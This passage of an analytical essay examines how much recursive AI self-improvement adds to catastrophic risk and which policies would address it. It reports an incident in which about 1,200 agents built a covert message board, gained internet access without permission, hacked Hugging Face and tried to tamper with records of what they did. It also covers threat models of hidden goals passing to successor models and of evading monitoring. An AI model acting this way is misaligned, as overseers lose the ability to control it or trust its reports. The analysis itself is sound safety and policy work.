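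AIs might not cooperate on that scale. Those with different goals would have reasons to compete, and some might do better by making deals with people. Copies of a single model seem more likely to share a goal. Competition among AIs would therefore protect people best if the world relied on many independently trained systems, at least some of which reliably did what people asked.

### Is intelligence enough to take control?

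Like Chollet and Hanson, Grace argues that people owe most of their power to shared knowledge and tools, not to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can buy drinks from across the ocean.

The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than any person shouldn't be able to match a whole society. Intelligence also seems to bring only modest advantages among people. By her rough figures, someone with an IQ of 130 earns about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

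This objection is strong against the idea of a single, slightly superhuman AI taking over the world, but less persuasive against hundreds of millions of copies, which could form something like a society of their own. Grace herself thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating.

But AI would also need opportunities to use its abilities. Grace notes that people might not let AIs own property, vote or keep what they earn, which would make it harder for them to accumulate power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions change slowly. If banks, armies and power companies take decades to give AI authority over important decisions, a hostile AI will have fewer ways to do damage in the meantime. Such limits work only as long as AI cannot get around them by hacking or by persuading people to act on its behalf.

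Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. A superhuman designer can't make a fork twice as useful, and weather is too chaotic for anyone to predict very far ahead. Such limits make it less likely that an AI could overwhelm people with miraculous inventions. In a conflict, however, an AI would only have to do better than the people and other AIs trying to stop it, even if it fell far short of the best possible performance.

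Grace's broadest objection is that the argument would also predict catastrophe from corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and can do things that no individual can, and their aims don't fully match what people want, yet they have not ended humanity. She concludes that the argument must leave out whatever makes AI different. One likely difference is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, report crimes or resign. A corporation also can't survive without human workers and customers. AI would be more dangerous the less it needed people, so the fourth premise should probably include that condition. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could be confident that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

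### Is the loop logically necessary?

The objections about warnings, rivals and physical limits are reasons to think a catastrophe is less likely, and some of them are stronger if progress is slow. But none of them means that a catastrophe requires self-improvement. That would be true only if there were no other route to one, such as people building a dangerous superhuman AI by themselves or large numbers of human-level AIs doing comparable harm.

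Nobody has shown this. A proof that AI could never help to improve AI would rule out only one of the ways the fourth premise could come true.

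## How much does self-improvement add to the danger?

AI might be able to cause a catastrophe without improving itself, but most of the risk could still come from recursive self-improvement. Similarly, people who have never smoked sometimes get lung cancer, but smoking causes most cases.

How much the loop adds depends on the chance of an intelligence explosion, the risk of catastrophe if there is one, and the risk if there isn't. With invented figures of 50, 20 and 5 per cent:

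- risk from worlds with an explosion = 0.5 × 20% = 10%
- risk from worlds without one = 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%
- total risk = 12.5%

Four fifths of the total risk comes from worlds with an intelligence explosion. Preventing the explosion would cut the total by only 60 per cent, to 5 per cent, because those worlds would still face the risk that AI poses without one.

Other figures, also invented, give very different answers.

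| Chance of an explosion | Risk with one | Risk without one | Total risk | Effect of preventing the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | Falls by 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% | Falls by 23% |
| 50% | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | Falls by 14% |
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 4% | Rises by 25% |

The third row fits someone who thinks people will probably fail to control advanced AI however fast it develops. The last row fits someone who expects automated researchers to make AI safer than people could.

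The arithmetic also depends on the other risk staying the same if the explosion is prevented. If preventing it let a less careful company take the lead, and the other risk rose from 5 per cent to 8, the reduction in the first row would be 36 per cent instead of 60.

### Could safety research keep up?

Ord thinks the loop would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, careful discussion within companies and society's efforts to respond. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping pace.

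But automated researchers can work on safety too. Claude agents have already beaten two human researchers on one safety problem. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), OpenAI has said that recursive self-improvement can help align models with human values, but that this does not make rapid self-improvement a goal to pursue.

This reply works only if safety research speeds up about as much as capabilities research. Suppose a dangerous capability and the safety work it requires would each take ten years at today's pace. If AI makes both ten times as fast, both are ready in a year. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but safety work only three times as fast, the safety work is 30 per cent complete when the capability arrives.

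Safety may well lag, partly because improving it by trial and error would require a reliable score for whether a model is hiding its goals, and nobody has one. Chan and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to use AI to oversee AI reliably, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI.

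But a company can choose what its automated researchers work on. If it assigned most of them to safety, the loop could reduce risk for a time. The reply therefore gives a stronger reason to direct automated research towards safety than to expect competing companies to do so.

### Fewer chances to learn from mistakes

Ord also expects larger jumps in capability between releases, which would leave society fewer moderately powerful systems to learn from. A company that builds five models before a dangerous one has five chances to discover what goes wrong, but it would have only one chance if self-improvement led to the dangerous model after a single intermediate one.

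Mistakes also take time to find. OpenAI discovered two critical incidents only months after they happened. If a company needs three months to find a flaw in a model and trains a new model every month, it will have trained three more by the time it finds the flaw. Automated monitoring could shorten the delay, so faster safety work helps, but some failures appear only after many people have used a system for a long time.

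Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research will have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. But they also note that AI might become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics or hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general. That would give people more time to learn.

### One bad system could shape the rest

If people train ten models separately and each has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a harmful hidden goal, the tenth model's chance of having one is 5 per cent. If each model instead builds the next, and a harmful goal always passes on once acquired, the tenth model's chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. That model is also probably the most capable of the ten.

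Models would not pass on real goals so reliably, and developers might catch some of them. Still, Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more common but less understood until people lose control.

An AI could deliberately corrupt its successors, or escape the systems meant to contain it. Chan and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to illustrate the danger of escape. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that a large group of agents can defeat a plan that relies on keeping them apart. It is not evidence that they would corrupt a successor, because they were not building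 one.

Having AI do more safety research is least reassuring here, because the models doing it may have harmful goals themselves. A million copies of such a model checking the next one could make matters worse. Anthropic suggests that well-aligned models might instead find solutions people have missed, or halt development if they couldn't. Both possibilities require the models to be trustworthy before they take over the work. Using separately trained models from other companies as checkers would reduce the dependence on one model's goals.

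### Wider leads and weaker checks on power

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If recursive self-improvement makes its progress ten times as fast, those six months amount to five years of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Chan and colleagues also apply the point to governments. Checks within and between states work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack or threaten to attack before that happened. Leaders who automated important government work would need help from fewer people to seize power.

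Better alignment would not solve this, since an AI that faithfully obeys whoever controls it could make a seizure of power easier. A more relevant reply is that others may copy the leader's advances, which Chan and colleagues agree could help preserve checks on power. But copying would have to speed up along with AI progress. If progress were ten times faster than today, a rival three months behind would lag by what now takes two and a half years.

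### What researchers think

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen thought it would amplify other risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of opinion in the field. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who already work on a risk are more likely to consider it serious. The first author alone sorted the answers into themes, with Claude classifying some of the participants' positions, so nobody independently checked the themes. The interviews took place in 2025, before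 the evidence of faster progress in 2026.

Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth. Staff at leading AI companies said they regularly discussed these scenarios internally, while a participant from academia said that anyone raising them risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Company staff thought the difference arose because they had seen the progress at first hand. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

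Researchers outside the study are divided too. ABC News quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calling fully automated AI research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replied that a kind of self-improvement had been happening for years, since people used older models to write code for newer ones. He said attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

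### How policy depends on the answer

If self-improvement accounts for most of the danger, governments and companies should watch for automated research and be ready to slow it. If it adds little, they should concentrate on safeguards that work however AI becomes capable. The main proposals differ in how much they depend on self-improvement.

| Measure | If AI does most of the research | If people do most of it |
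|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated research | Triggers stronger safeguards | Has no effect |
| Reports on automation | Show how fast the loop is running | Show that people still drive progress |
| Waiting period before a new model does research | Slows each round | Has little effect |
| Cap on computing power for capabilities research | Slows progress | Slows progress |
| Limit on capability | Holds AI at the limit | Holds AI at the limit |
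| Coordinated pause | Stops progress while it lasts | Stops progress while it lasts |
| Tests and defences against attacks | Help if they can keep up | Help |

### Thresholds and disclosure

Anthropic already treats a doubling of its pace as a threshold for automated research, but it is hard to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. A forecaster in Field and colleagues' study said that a concrete red line becomes "decoupled" from the danger it is meant to capture. For example, a model might reach the benchmark score named in a rule without speeding up research much. A rule against "self-improvement" would address the danger more directly but be harder to apply.

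Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Participants in the interview study disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured transparency. Half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use. If they are right, tests that begin when a model goes on sale could miss the period that matters most.

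Chan and colleagues say that present reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to report. They want companies to disclose:

- what share of research contributions comes from AI
- how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers
- how people oversee the AI systems, and any incidents involving them

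These figures would help show how strong the loop is and what limits it. They would be useful even if no explosion came, since they might show that expensive emergency measures were unnecessary. But disclosing them wouldn't slow anything by itself.

### Speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that companies should slow their progress, but not halt it, so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

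As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Parekh also reports that Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

If a round of the loop takes 90 days, a 14-day wait stretches it to 104, so there are about 13 per cent fewer rounds in a given period. A 90-day wait would halve the number. The effect could be smaller, because older models can continue the research during the wait. But a fixed wait matters more as the loop speeds up. If a round took only a week, a 14-day wait would make it three times as long. A wait also sets a minimum time between generations of models, which rules out the most extreme acceleration through new models. It would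 not cover improvements to a model's harness.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a wait of 14 days per generation of Claude absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations would be enough to reach a critical level once the self-improvement loop takes off. The waits would then add 12 weeks in total, or about a year and a half if each lasted 90 days.

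Another kind of speed limit restricts computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, as in Cotra's square-root formula. With the same human staff, better methods would arrive at about 55 per cent of the old rate (√(20/66)). If AI running on the same chips did all the research, both inputs would shrink and the rate would fall to about 30 per cent. The cap would therefore slow automated research more than human research.

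The company would have to record what its chips were doing, and auditors would have to check. Dean and Larsen think simple records would make cheating too easy, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which work counts as capabilities research. The rules would include some harmless work to avoid missing work that speeds AI up. Companies could still use the remaining chips for safety research, helping it catch up with capabilities research.

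### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, instead of limiting the process that produces it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, they wrote that these limits should evolve and that passing each one should require adequate safeguards. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

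Such a limit would apply whether people or AI had made the improvements. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism has some force, because limits that evolve don't restrain anyone until someone decides where they are and who may move them.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, another way to express a model's loss on text, as a yardstick. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered this a much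 better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

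Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. A company could also change its training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

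Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but add a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would combine a limit that applies to any capable model with a warning specific to self-improvement. It would also bring back the problem of measuring the speedup, for which estimates so far differ widely.

### A coordinated pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop, a way for each to check that the others had stopped, and agreement on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that continued in secret could take the lead. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic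 thinks this would mainly change which company was ahead.

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would follow it with negotiations on an international slowdown. If those failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

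Their disagreement depends mainly on how long safety work will take. Amodei believes that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could not provide enough time. Slow self-improvement would make the problem less urgent, but there would still be a case for a pause if people could build dangerous systems themselves.

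### Safeguards for either case

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Only automated research is specifically about the self-improvement loop. Chan and colleagues also recommend better medical defences against biological attacks, isolated environments for testing AI, emergency plans and legal limits on how governments use AI. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even without an intelligence explosion. Some take years to set up, so waiting for proof of an explosion would mean starting too late.

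In the invented figures, where an explosion has a 50 per cent chance, halving that chance cuts total risk from 12.5 to 8.75 per cent, a reduction of 30 per cent. A general safeguard that made catastrophe 30 per cent less likely in every world would reduce the total equally. If the chance of an explosion were only 10 per cent, halving it would cut total risk by about 12 per cent, while the general safeguard would still cut it by 30 per cent.

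But a safeguard that works at today's pace may fail at ten times that pace. If the same safeguard helped only in worlds without an explosion, it would cut the original total by just 6 per cent. Tests that take months to run and defences that take years to build are most likely to fail this way, unless a speed limit gives people time to use them.
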